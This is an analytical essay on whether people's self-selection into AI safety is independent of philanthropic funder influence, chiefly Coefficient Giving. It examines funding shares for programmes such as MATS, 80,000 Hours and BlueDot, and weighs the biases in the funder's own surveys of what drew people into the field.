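# Whether self-selection into AI safety is independent of funder influence

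## The dispute and the claim to be tested

AI safety is a field of research and policy work on the harms artificial intelligence could cause, above all those from systems much more capable than people. People in the field work at universities, non-profits, governments and AI companies. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who treated artificial general intelligence (AI that would match or exceed people at most kinds of task) as an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-run prospects. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* later recast that worry as five engineering problems. One is reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with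 limited resources, treats reducing existential risk as a moral priority and has heavily influenced the field's direction.

Researchers disagree about what counts as AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, examine the simplest definition, on which a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. They find it appealing but argue that it fits badly with how the field's own researchers and organisations talk. The choice of definition affects any claim that people in the field agree. Under the simple definition, somebody who studies biased hiring software is an AI safety researcher, and opinion in the field varies widely. If membership requires worry about catastrophe from future systems, some of the agreement about catastrophe follows from the definition. People who argue about the influence of funders mostly mean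 the narrower community with roots in effective altruism.

Field-building is work meant to bring people into a field and train them. The topic page *Building the field of AI safety* on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, describes it as interventions aimed at "growing, shaping or otherwise improving" AI safety as an intellectual community. Much of the dispute is about whether a funder can grow the field without shaping it.

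Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. It calls field-building "capacity-building". *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, written by a member of its capacity-building team, describes the team's remit as roughly to increase "the amount of talent aiming to prevent unprecedented, globally catastrophic events". The grantees it lists include MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors; BlueDot Impact, which runs courses; 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice; and university groups. Programmes like these are funded routes, meaning fellowships, courses, student groups, events or advice services that philanthropic funders pay for and that lead people into the field.

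### Two explanations of the same agreement

People in AI safety tend to agree that advanced AI is seriously dangerous and that the danger is worth devoting a career to reducing, but they disagree about much else. For example, *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reports that Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, has called the recent enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) "misguided".

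One explanation is self-selection: people enter a field because of views or interests they already hold. Marine biologists tend to care about the sea, for example, and nobody attributes that to their funders. According to Transformer, many of today's most prominent safety researchers say Yudkowsky's writing, including his Harry Potter fan fiction, was formative in their decision to join. Joining also used to hurt a researcher's reputation, so those who joined probably believed in the work. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told the publication that until quite recently most academics wrote the subject off as "very fringe".

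The other explanation is funder influence, meaning any effect a funder's choices have on who is in the field or what they believe, whether or not the funder intended it. This definition is deliberately broad, so it includes cases where the funder gives no instructions and the researchers sincerely believe what they say.

Most people understand "funder influence" narrowly, as researchers echoing whoever pays them or hiding their disagreement for fear of losing a grant. Self-selection is a good defence against the charge of echoing. If a researcher held her convictions before she received a grant, the grant did not produce them. She would also say the same things without the money, so her agreement with the funder is no sign of pressure. Some critics of the field's research accept that the researchers are sincere. Transformer quotes a team that criticised research on "scheming" (AI systems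 covertly pursuing goals of their own) but still described most safety researchers as "motivated by genuine concern". The team argued that this concern can lead people to read too much into their results.

The self-selection defence is weaker against the charge that people stay silent out of fear. That charge concerns the minority who disagree, and the sincerity of nine colleagues is very little evidence that the tenth feels free to speak.

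The objection to the defence grants that the convictions are real, but disputes the assumption that the more prior conviction explains, the less funder influence can explain. A person needs both a reason to enter a field and a way in. Suppose one philanthropy pays for the student group where a worried undergraduate first meets people who share her worry, the adviser who tells her which jobs exist, and the fellowship that gets her one. Her worry came first, but the funder still helped determine that she, rather than somebody with other worries, ended up in the field. If her case is typical, self-selection is one of the channels through which the money influences the field.

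Ordinary safeguards against conflicts of interest would miss funders' influence on who enters the field. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes eight duties for research on alignment (making AI systems act in accordance with human values), including one that requires authors to disclose all funding and relevant conflicts. Such a rule covers a paper's funding, but an author who entered the field five years ago through a funded course and fellowship may have nothing to declare today.

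### Who has made the objection

Carla Zoe Cremer made an earlier version of the argument in 2020, about effective altruism in general, drawing on her experience of the movement since 2015. She wrote about "value-alignment", the movement's term for agreement in values and outlook. She proposed that people who want to do the most good per dollar prefer colleagues who already agree with them, since a like-minded group spends less time arguing about basics. In her account, the leaders of the central organisations choose whom to fund and whom to admit. These leaders resembled one another to begin with, and some of them move between giving grants and receiving them. Over time everybody can see which type of person the organisations favour, so people who fit apply, while others leave or never join.

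In Cremer's model, then, the choices of leaders and funders help cause self-selection, which comes late in the process. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. She thought it made the movement less able to correct itself, because a group with few deep dissenters has few people in a position to notice its mistakes. Her account also includes the charge of fearful silence, since she reported that others who shared her concerns had kept them private for fear of losing respect or funding.

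Cremer's best evidence was that effective altruists disproportionately favoured consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its outcomes. Between 64% and 81% did so in surveys from 2014 to 2019, compared with 23% of professional philosophers. She suggested that pre-selection, a shared reading list or groupthink might explain the difference, but allowed that the effective altruists might simply be right. The surveys don't establish which explanation is correct, and they cover the whole movement rather than its AI safety wing specifically. Cremer acknowledged that data on how much people in the movement differ in their thinking were sparse.

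Another internal critique, *What actually is “value-alignment”?*, claims that people who use the term usually mean commitment to a particular package of views, which it labels "EA orthodoxy", and not just the shared aim of doing good. If that is correct, anyone who screens applicants for value-alignment also screens them for opinions. A further critique, *How avoiding drastic career changes could support EA*, was prompted by a conversation with the founder of an AI safety career service at a 2022 conference. It raises the concern that organisations steer newcomers into favoured careers without taking them through the reasoning. Someone who enters that way has deferred to an adviser rather than selected herself on conviction.

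The main academic treatment is *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, which Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang published in the journal First Monday in April 2024. It describes AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. According to an abstract at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the paper argues that several overlapping communities have merged into one, which sustains itself through "mutually reinforcing community-building and knowledge production practices".

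Ahmed's team closely described four places where the community forms and passes on its ideas: online community-building (including career advising and web forums), AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed said the team began by looking at the FTX Future Fund, the short-lived grant-maker of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. She said the recruits came mostly from computer science, engineering, statistics and mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics, and that they read the same few books.

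Career advising matters to the thesis because it turns an interest into a job. The authors list career programmes among the ways the community spreads its ideas, and they argue that having members in companies, universities and policy organisations secures the community a continuing say in debates about AI. They open with an imagined computer science undergraduate who cares about the ethics of the technology she is learning to build. Looking for like-minded people, she joins a student organisation, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds the forums and decides on a career in AI risk. She then takes a job building language models and reads the community's safety papers in her spare time.

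The student's story may be awkward for both sides of the dispute. She selects herself, in that she has a concern and goes looking for people who share it. But her initial concern is general, and it could have led her to work on surveillance or labour conditions. She gets the specific belief that AI might end humanity from the group and the book. The story is presented as a close approximation of real careers, and perhaps it is. A description of four sites can show how ideas travel through a community, but not how many of the people there would have joined some other way. Estimating that requires a comparison with people whom the forums and advisers never reached.

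Ahmed went further in conversation on Overthink, saying that the mix of effective altruism and AI safety would not have caught public attention as it did without hundreds of millions of philanthropic dollars. She gave no estimate to support this counterfactual claim.

Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society, who co-edited the First Monday issue, comes closest to stating the objection explicitly. Interviewed by Hendrix (2024) in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, he said that Ahmed's paper showed a funded recruitment effort, "a funnel that pulls scientists and policy-oriented folks into a very specific ideology". He meant TESCREAL, an acronym that the philosopher Émile Torres coined for a bundle of beliefs including transhumanism and effective altruism. Metcalf gave the example of congressional fellowships, on which he said aligned non-profits spend $10 million a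 year, and asked how many other views would be available if the money had been given without that kind of purpose.

In a few spoken sentences he described the money, the route in, the narrowing of views and the intention, but he gave no reason to think that the people in the funnel would otherwise have gone elsewhere. In the same conversation, Ahmed described people whom the money or the community had reached without fully converting them, which is awkward for his account. She recalled professors who had used FTX money to buy themselves out of a semester's teaching and thought of it as just another grant. She had also met people wearing effective altruist merchandise who told her that they liked the community but did not accept all the ideas.

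Burrell and Metcalf (2024), in *Introduction for the special issue*, argue that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what authors can say in mainstream computer science publications. This related complaint is about companies and publishing, and it could be true even if philanthropies are blameless. The article in Transformer is closer to the question of funder influence. It notes that "a tight circle of EA-aligned donors" pays for training programmes such as MATS and ARENA, and it links the close ties between funders and researchers to groupthink. It also reports that Hendrycks blames the popularity of mechanistic interpretability partly on grantmakers' sentiments, which would be a case of funders' preferences influencing what researchers study.

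### The objection in four premises

None of these authors sets the argument out from beginning to end. The version below is a reconstruction from the parts they supply.

1. A few funders pay for the routes into the field.
2. Those routes cause much of the entry.
3. The routes sort people by their views, or change their views.
4. The sorting follows the funder's preferences.

A weak version of the objection requires only premises 1 and 2. If they hold, the funder affects who works in AI safety, since many people in the field would be doing something else had the money gone elsewhere. This is funder influence as defined above, even if the field's opinions are exactly what they would have been without the funder.

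The strong version concludes that the funder affects what the field believes, and it needs all four premises. Premise 4 is easy to overlook. Suppose a fellowship picks people for programming skill, and skilled programmers happen to be less worried than average about AI. The fellowship would then change the balance of opinion in the field, perhaps against the funder's view. A critic who says the field shares its funders' views has to show that the sorting favors those views.

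The self-selection defence applies unevenly to the four premises. It does not address premise 1. It is an objection to premise 2, on the ground that committed people would have entered the field anyway. It is only a partial objection to premise 3. Evidence that researchers held their views before they encountered any programme counts against the idea that programmes change minds, but it is also what one would expect if programmes sort applicants by their existing views.

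A funder could affect the field in three ways, any one of which could occur without the others. A scale effect occurs when funding makes the field larger but leaves its mix of views unchanged. A composition effect occurs when funding changes the mix by changing who enters or stays, which doesn't require anyone to change their mind. A persuasion effect occurs when a programme changes its participants' views. A scale effect alone could make the weak objection true, but the strong objection requires a composition or persuasion effect. Researchers can't distinguish composition from persuasion with a single survey of the field's opinions, because both change the balance of views.

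### What "independent of the funder" could mean

The word "independent" is still ambiguous. People use it in at least four senses, two of which apply to a person and two to the field as a whole.

The simplest sense of independence is that no funder money appears in a person's path, whether as a grant, a fellowship or a free course. This is the easiest sense to check and probably the least informative. A student might read *Superintelligence* at school, win a university-funded doctoral place to work on alignment, and then spend a summer on a philanthropic fellowship. Her path includes funder money, but she would have entered the field anyway. Another student might never take funder money or attend a funded event, but hear about the field from a friend whom a funded student group had recruited. He would not have entered the field without the funder, even though none of its money appears in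 his path.

In a second sense, a person's entry into AI safety is independent of a programme or funder if they would have entered without it. Entry that would not have happened without it is called counterfactual. The flatmate's entry is counterfactual, whereas the student would have entered anyway.

A third sense of independence applies to the field rather than to individuals. The field is independent in this sense if its mix of views would have been the same without the funder. Suppose a funder doubles the size of the field with fellowships, drawing the fellows by lot from people who would not otherwise have entered and whose opinions match those of existing members. The mix of views stays the same, even though the funder brought in half the field. Conversely, a course might change the mix without bringing anyone in, if all its participants had already signed contracts with safety organisations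 but the course persuaded a third of them that dangerous AI is much closer than they had thought.

In the last sense, the field depends on the funder if the funder could have changed its mix by choosing differently. The fellowship awarded by lottery leaves the mix unchanged, but the same funder could have reserved every place for people who study present-day harms such as biased algorithms. The field would then look quite different, so it depends on the funder in this sense even though its mix did not change. Whether this unused power counts as influence depends on whether we compare the actual world with one without the funder or with one in which the funder spent the same money on other people.

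A case can also fail the test of the mix and pass the test of power, but only if giving nothing does not count as one of the funder's choices. Suppose that only people who already fear catastrophe apply for AI safety fellowships, whatever the theme. Any fellowship money then tilts the field the same way, however the programme is designed. If giving nothing does count as a choice, the funder could have avoided the tilt, and any field that passes the test of power also passes the test of the mix.

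Defenders and critics tend to use "independent" in different senses. "Nobody paid me to believe this" is about one person's convictions. Every AI safety researcher could say it truthfully, and the balance of opinion in the field could still depend on which sincere people the funders had helped to enter it.

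## Who pays for the routes into AI safety

The first premise of the objection is that a few funders pay for the routes into the field. Newcomers may find this hard to judge because each stage usually involves a different organisation. Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models. He told Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving how he entered the field, and she included his account in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. Somebody gave him *Superintelligence* in his first week of university in 2015. He trained in machine learning, and in 2022 he began safety research on the side with money from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants, many to individuals. In early 2023 he joined MATS, where he developed a research agenda and found the first members of Apollo. Apollo's starting capital came from what he called the "AI safety philanthropic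 ecosystem".

Bergal picked her examples partly because they were successes, so we can't infer from them how common such a path is. They still give a fair idea of the usual stages.

### From first contact to first job

Philanthropic money widens the audience for AI risk, although people often first hear about it from a book, a blog or a friend, which need not involve philanthropy. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) describes itself as a top entry point into the effective altruism community and reports a stronger focus on artificial general intelligence. Good Ventures' *80,000 Hours — Marketing (2025)* records a grant of $2.7 million in February 2025 to expand the reach of 80,000 Hours' website, newsletter and advice service. 80,000 Hours budgeted $2.83 million for marketing that year, so the grant could have covered nearly all of it. Good Ventures is the foundation of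 Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It is Coefficient Giving's main source of money and pays many of the grants that Coefficient recommends.

The next stage is often a student group or a course. Coefficient has a separate application process for university groups. Under its old name, Open Philanthropy, it also issued a call for field-building proposals that included reading groups and meetups elsewhere. Some of these grants are small, such as the $77,000 it gave to AI Safety Argentina. BlueDot Impact's courses are free to participants, so someone else pays for every place. According to BlueDot Impact's *About us*, its first AI safety course had 400 participants in 2022, and the organisation has now trained over 10,000 people, some of them in biosecurity.

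A newcomer might get career advice from 80,000 Hours or Successif, both of which Open Philanthropy gave as examples of the advising programmes it had in mind. Besides Bergal's team, Coefficient Giving has a separate fund for effective giving and careers that also pays for this kind of work. Coefficient announced that this fund awarded about $13 million to 28 organisations in its 2026 round, although those organisations cover many causes besides AI.

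Fellowships pay people to do supervised research or policy work, typically for a few months. Besides funding MATS, Open Philanthropy gave $2.3 million for AI fellowships at ERA in 2025, and $461,069 to Training for Good for its running costs and a fellowship in European technology policy. It also gave $1.6 million that year to the London Initiative for Safe AI, a centre for safety researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI run and pay for their own fellowships.

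Someone who wants to change careers but can't afford a gap in income can apply for a transition grant. Coefficient Giving and BlueDot both offer them, and the Long-Term Future Fund has long supported individuals in this position. Since May 2026, Coefficient has assessed applications to its own scheme jointly with BlueDot. Coefficient said this arrangement would last several weeks and that it would still make the final decisions.

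Who pays varies most at the first job. AI companies and governments employ many safety researchers, and universities employ some. Non-profits tend to rely on grants, and 80,000 Hours' career guide *Grantmaking for AI safety* says that most organisations on its job board largely do. A few newcomers end up working for the funder. Max Nadeau, one of Bergal's examples, went from a workshop to teaching at a machine learning bootcamp, then to an internship at Redwood Research, and then to Coefficient, where he now helps to make grants for technical safety work.

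### How much of the money comes from Coefficient Giving

The best account of the total comes from Bergal, whose capacity-building team at Coefficient gave away over $150 million in 2025. Its 11 staff make up a third of Coefficient's AI grantmaking capacity. She lists its biggest grantees as MATS, the Centre for Effective Altruism, Constellation (a research centre in Berkeley), BlueDot, the London Initiative for Safe AI, Tarbell (which trains journalists to cover AI), 80,000 Hours, events run by the research organisation FAR.AI, and some university groups. Together they cover nearly every stage before a first job in AI safety.

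For comparison, 80,000 Hours puts Coefficient's 2025 spending on AI safety at over $400 million. Coefficient supplied that figure and had not published it by August 2026. Although Bergal's team also funds some work on other catastrophic risks, about a third of Coefficient's AI safety money seems to go towards bringing people into the field and supporting them.

We can tell how much a programme relies on Coefficient only by comparing its grants from Coefficient with its income, which is possible for three of the largest programmes. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists every donation since the start of 2024 by date and payer. 80,000 Hours' *Financial accounts* gives income by year, and Open Philanthropy published a list of its grants to the organisation. BlueDot publishes a running total of what it has raised, with separate figures only for 2024 ($5 million) and 2025 ($25 million), and two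 large grants of about those sizes are on record. The shares below are Coefficient's grants divided by the programme's income, counting Good Ventures' gifts as Coefficient's.

| Programme and period | Money received | From Coefficient | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, 2024 | $6.2 million | $4.0 million | 65% |
| MATS, 2025 | $20.9 million | $20.0 million | 96% |
| 80,000 Hours, 2023 | $17.8 million | $15.9 million | 89% |
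| 80,000 Hours, 2024 | $12.7 million | $6.6 million | 52% |
| 80,000 Hours, 2017–2024 | $52.5 million | $36.7 million | 70% |
| BlueDot, up to its earlier total | $35 million | about $30 million | about 85% |
| BlueDot, up to its 2026 total | $71 million | at least $30 million | over 40% |

The single-year figures vary widely because large grants arrive irregularly and may pay for several years of work. For 80,000 Hours, the eight-year figure is therefore the most informative. It is also much more precise than the organisation's list of donors, *Our donors*, which puts donations up to January 2026 at about £45 million and places Coefficient in the bracket "Over £20 million". That is consistent with a share as low as 45%, whereas the grant list points to about 70%. Either way, the next largest donor has given far less, between £1 million and £2 million.

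Coefficient didn't always provide so much of 80,000 Hours' funding. In 2017, when it was called Open Philanthropy, it planned to cap its next grant to the organisation at the amount other donors gave that year, among other limits. It granted $510,000 in 2018, when 80,000 Hours' income was $1.63 million. By 2023 it was supplying nearly 90% of a much larger income.

The figures for BlueDot are the least certain. Open Philanthropy recommended about $5 million over two years in 2024, and Good Ventures later recorded a grant of $25.6 million over three years. Those two grants account for most of the $35 million that BlueDot Impact used to report as its total funding. That total has since doubled, and BlueDot doesn't name the donors when it reports it. The new money might come from Coefficient, other donors, or both, so BlueDot's current reliance on Coefficient could be anything from moderate to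 almost complete.

On this evidence, premise 1 is true of the main funded routes, though "a few funders" understates the concentration at MATS in 2025, when one funder gave 96% of the cash. The premise is weaker for the start and end of the path, because many people first hear about AI risk without any funder's help, and companies and governments pay for many of the jobs. A high share also doesn't prove that a programme would have closed without Coefficient, since other donors may have held back because Coefficient was paying.

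### Other philanthropies, companies and governments

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave about $35 million in 2025, most of it for reducing existential risk from AI. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed over $60 million to AI safety. Their combined total is less than a quarter of what Coefficient gave, and much of it pays for research and policy work rather than routes into the field. MATS received $289,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025, or about 1% of its donations.

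Some organisations have a broader funding base. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology among the principal supporters for 2025. But FAR.AI mainly does research, and its events are only part of what that money supports. Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in 2019, so the list may be less varied than it looks.

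AI companies have so far given the independent programmes little. MATS reports compute credits worth an estimated $35,000 from Anthropic in 2024, $100,000 from Google in 2025 and $120,000 from OpenAI in 2026, plus credits of unstated value from Thinking Machines. Leading AI developers and philanthropic partners also set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with over $10 million. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists research projects, such as evaluations of whether AI agents could help cause large-scale harm. Such projects may employ junior researchers, but recruitment isn't their purpose. The companies probably influence entry into the field more through their own fellowships and hiring.

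Governments have spent much larger sums. One person compiled a dataset of 323 events in the history of AI safety up to June 2026 and concluded that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. The largest government items are about $159 million for Britain's AI Security Institute and its related programmes, $74 million for a programme at the British research agency ARIA, and $36.5 million for Canada's safety institute. If that conclusion were right, and if the money paid for people to enter the field, premise 1 would be out of date.

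There are good reasons to doubt the first of those conditions. The comparison uses 79 itemised grants (specific sums that the compiler could trace to a funder and a year), worth $764 million in total. Philanthropies still lead governments over the whole period, by roughly $415 million to $339 million, so the claim that governments have overtaken them can only be about recent years. Yet for 2024 to mid-2026 the itemised grants from all funders come to about $335 million, which is less than Coefficient alone gave to AI safety in 2025 by 80,000 Hours' figure. The dataset must therefore leave out a great deal of philanthropy, while some of its government entries are announced budgets for several years ahead. Public bodies announce their budgets prominently, while philanthropies publish some grants late or never, and this difference alone might make governments appear to have overtaken them.

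The second condition looks no better. Most of the government money pays for evaluations, research and the running of new institutes. The compiler files Britain's original AI taskforce under field-building, but the taskforce affected newcomers mainly by creating jobs at the end of the route into the field. 80,000 Hours reports that many recruits to government safety institutes came from non-profits and had gained their experience in grant-supported fellowships or research programmes. In those cases, a philanthropy had paid for their training before a government hired them. Public research grants that support doctoral students are a clearer case of government money paying for entry, but they can also include philanthropic money. Open Philanthropy contributed about $5 million to a $20 million safety programme at the US National Science Foundation.

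A bigger change may come from people who have grown rich at AI companies. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that Anthropic staff and the OpenAI Foundation could spend $37 billion to $100 billion a year on philanthropy, across all causes, once the two companies go public. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. 80,000 Hours guesses that all philanthropic funding of AI safety up to mid-2026 came to less than $5 billion, so even a small fraction of the new money could end Coefficient's dominance.

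New donors from Anthropic would not necessarily have different views. BlueDot's alumni include people at Anthropic, and 80,000 Hours and MATS have been sending people towards safety careers for years. Some of these donors will probably have entered the field through routes that Coefficient paid for. They would also have a financial connection to Anthropic, whose products the field is supposed to scrutinise, which is a different concern from the one about Coefficient.

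### How the money trail can mislead

Tracing a programme's funding means matching its own list of donors to payments in the funders' records, then checking both against the accounts. The named payer is often an intermediary. In 2025 MATS received Coefficient's money through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, and other gifts directly from Good Ventures. Counting these by payer would give three donors. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation also passed on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's gift that year, so counting by payer would also merge two separate funders into one.

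Regranting, in which one organisation receives a grant and passes the money on, makes the original source even harder to identify. MATS's figures for 2024 include $1.5 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which handled the programme's finances until MATS became independent. Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — SERI MATS 4.0* reproduces a record in which Open Philanthropy says it funded the fourth cohort through that initiative and another charity, AI Safety Support. If the $1.5 million also came from Coefficient, then Coefficient supplied 89% of MATS's 2024 donations rather than 65%. BlueDot has awarded $12.6 million in grants. Someone who changes careers with one of these grants would reasonably name BlueDot as their funder, even if the money came from Coefficient.

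We also can't tell from a grant total how many people a programme moved into the field. Gabriel Wu, who now works on alignment at OpenAI, told Bergal that he started out at Harvard in a group of seven to ten people who met weekly in a dining hall to talk about existential risk. That can't have cost much. An expensive programme might mostly train people who had already decided to enter the field. Funders know about this problem. BlueDot Impact tells applicants in *Career Transition Grants* that they needn't prove the move would be impossible without a grant, but that it wants to understand what the money would change, which might only be how soon they start.

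Counting payers can also exaggerate how many people decide what gets funded. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), an appeal by a research organisation that planned to run fellowships, says that Longview and Coefficient have both evaluated and endorsed it and are recommending it to donors in their networks. If twenty people gave on that advice, twenty payers would be relying on two assessments. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, reported that it directed more than $1 billion across all causes in 2025, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, more than double the previous year's amount from such donors. If an outside donor pays for a fellowship because Coefficient recommended it, Coefficient still chose the programme.

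Coefficient's staff give away other people's money. The 80,000 Hours guide warns prospective grantmakers that their funders may override them, and mentions that Good Ventures stopped funding some of the smaller causes that Coefficient had supported. The preferences of Tuna and Moskovitz may therefore affect who enters the field, as may those of the 11 people on Bergal's team.

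## How many people enter because of a funded route

Premise 2 of the objection is that many of the people who enter AI safety do so because of funded routes. Nobody has published a proper measurement of this. Most of the evidence is testimony, in which people already in the field tell a funder or a programme what influenced them. The most detailed comes from two surveys Coefficient Giving ran in 2020 and 2023.

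### The funder's two surveys

In 2020, the funder, then called Open Philanthropy, ran an invitation-only survey to learn which kinds of community-building were worth funding. It asked advisers in technical AI safety, biosecurity, community-building and several other fields to recommend people whose careers looked unusually valuable and who had come to the advisers' attention since about 2017. It sent 242 invitations and received 217 replies. It paid respondents $200 each for a questionnaire that probably took about three hours.

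The questionnaire asked respondents for anything since their early teens that had increased the good they could expect to do, then had them choose the four most important factors. Open Philanthropy counted 867 answers. About half had no clear connection to effective altruism or its neighbouring communities, such as those crediting supportive families or the respondent's own altruism. Only 38% of the answers named a specific person, organisation, piece of writing or discussion group. Within that 38%, organisations accounted for roughly 40% (about 15% of all answers), individual people 30%, writings 15%, and groups and forums 10%.

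Respondents later rated a list of 34 organisations, writings and meeting places. In *Introduction & Takeaways*, Rose reports that organisations received 60–70% of the credit on these questions, writings 20–30%, and groups and forums 10–20%. Organisations do better here partly because the list left out personal contacts such as family. Their share also isn't the share of funded routes, because it includes employers such as OpenAI and excludes funded university groups, which are counted under "groups and forums".

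The 2023 survey was similar, and *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* gives its main results. The 329 respondents included staff of AI companies and of safety and policy organisations, and promising people early in their careers. They too gave their four most important influences without a list to choose from, and 60% named at least one programme or organisation that Coefficient's capacity-building team was funding. The most common influences were university groups (named by 25% of respondents), 80,000 Hours (20%), the effective altruism conferences EA Global and EAGx (12%), and Yudkowsky's writing (11%).

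MATS and BlueDot are now among the team's biggest grantees, but only six people in these answers named MATS, and only five named an online introductory course in AI safety. The 60% figure is mostly evidence about student groups, career advice and conferences, and provides very little evidence about the fellowships and courses that have grown so much since.

### Which way the errors push

The funder asked the questions, so anyone hoping for a grant had a reason to be generous about its programmes, and in 2020 Open Philanthropy could see who had written each answer. The way it asked also seems to have mattered a lot. Open Philanthropy ranked first or second among the influences when respondents chose from the list, but 13th or 15th when they answered unprompted. It advised readers to mostly ignore its high ranking. The 60% from 2023 comes from an unprompted question, so it is less affected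 by this problem, but respondents still knew who was asking, which probably pushes the figure up.

The way respondents were recruited also pushes the figure up. Coefficient found some of the 2023 respondents through capacity-building organisations, whose contacts are more likely to credit them. In 2020, some of the advisers who recommended people worked at organisations on the list. Invitees also generally had to know effective altruist ideas well or have a strong relationship with somebody in the community. A machine learning professor who had become worried about AI on her own and knew nobody in the movement would probably not have been invited.

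Two surveys suggest how large this kind of bias can be. 80,000 Hours recruited for its 2022 user survey partly through its own newsletter, podcast and website, and through emails to people it had advised. Of those who answered, 61% called it the most influential effective altruist resource for their careers. In Coefficient's 2023 sample, only 20% put 80,000 Hours among their top four influences. The questions differ, so the gap isn't all bias, but I doubt the wording accounts for most of it.

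Both surveys also missed people who left or never started. Rose describes the 2020 results as primarily "data about success stories". Suppose a student group draws in ten people and deters five others who would have entered without it. A survey of the people who stayed would count ten entrants due to the group, when the field gained only five. So the results overstate the net effect, although we don't know by how much.

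Because the survey data are old, they could overstate or understate the share of people who now enter through a funded route. Most of the influences in the 2020 survey date from 2015 to 2018, and most of those in the 2023 survey from 2020 to 2022. Fellowships and courses are far larger now, which should have increased that share. But AI is also in the news constantly, so more people may get interested without help. Bergal thinks newcomers now more often encounter AI safety directly, whereas many used to arrive through effective altruism. If so, the figures for general effective altruism groups and conferences are probably too high for today's entrants.

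Both samples covered people working on, or considering work on, catastrophic risks in general, not just AI. The 2020 sample included people working in biosecurity and on building the effective altruism movement. Including the movement builders would tend to inflate the result, since someone whose job is running student groups has very likely been through one. AI researchers can also enter the field through companies and ordinary computer science departments.

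Other errors could make the 60% too low. It leaves out a programme that came fifth in somebody's list, and a student group that recruited the friend who then recruited the respondent. Respondents may also credit their own judgement with something they learned in a reading group. Open Philanthropy noted, in a discussion of when people wished they had first heard of effective altruism, that respondents might want to seem as if they had always been sympathetic to its ideas, or might remember their old beliefs as closer to their present ones than they were.

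The 60% figure is probably too high for AI safety as a whole, mainly because of how the funder found its respondents. Readers can easily miss these qualifications when others cite the figure. For example, 80,000 Hours' career guide *AI safety fieldbuilding* describes what appears to be the same survey as one of several hundred people "in the field", of whom "over 60%" cited a specific field-building project.

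The best available check is Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, which the funder did not run. It had about ten times as many respondents as Open Philanthropy's survey that year, and they did not need an invitation. Open Philanthropy compared how the two groups had first heard of effective altruism or related ideas, and the results looked broadly similar. Personal contacts were the most common source in both. Podcasts introduced about 2% of Open Philanthropy's respondents and 7% of the EA Survey's, probably because Open Philanthropy reached fewer recent arrivals.

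This is some evidence that the funder's sample was not very unusual in how its members first heard of the ideas, but it doesn't validate what they said about their careers. Respondents to both surveys also already knew the movement, so comparing the surveys can't correct for the missing machine learning professor. Rethink Priorities asked about positive and negative influences separately, and cautions that the answers can't necessarily be used to compare the total good or harm each factor did.

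### From influence to counterfactual entry

Even a perfect survey of influences would not show whether premise 2 is true. A programme can be one of the four most important influences on a person's career even if she would have entered the field without it. She might have found another programme, or taken the same job a year later. Julian Hazell, who makes AI governance grants at Coefficient, told Bergal that a career grant and a fellowship were very important to his path, but that he would probably have ended up in AI governance regardless.

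About 197 of the 329 respondents (60%) named a programme. If a tenth of them would not have entered without it, the programmes account for about 20 entrants, or 6% of the sample. If half would not have entered, the programmes account for about 99, or 30%. The other 132 respondents could also include people who would not have entered without the programmes, such as those whose friends had come through a student group. If a tenth of the 132 are in that position, they add about 13 people, or 4% of the sample.

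We can't tell from the published results which of these numbers is closest. Even 6% would support the weak version of the objection, that the funder has some effect on who works in the field. But I don't think anyone would call 6% "much of the entry", whereas 30% would qualify.

80,000 Hours makes a similar calculation for BlueDot, which it says has reached more than 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom now work full-time in AI safety. It reasons that if the courses made each of those people about 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot is responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. In a note, it acknowledges complications, such as alumni who will later leave the field and the work of volunteers and others outside BlueDot's staff, but considers 100 a reasonable approximation.

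80,000 Hours gives no data for the 10% figure, which it seems to intend as a cautious assumption, and the answer depends almost entirely on it. The figure has to mean a relative increase, for instance from a 50% chance of joining to 55%, so about 91 of 1,000 entrants would owe their entry to the course. If BlueDot had instead raised the chance of joining by ten percentage points for each of the 7,000 people it reached, it would be responsible for about 700 careers.

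The same guide puts the whole field at over a thousand full-time people in 2025. The dates and definitions may differ, but if that figure is even roughly comparable to the count of 1,000, a large share of the field has had some contact with BlueDot. This could be because BlueDot brings in a great many people, or because people tend to take an introductory course once they have decided to enter.

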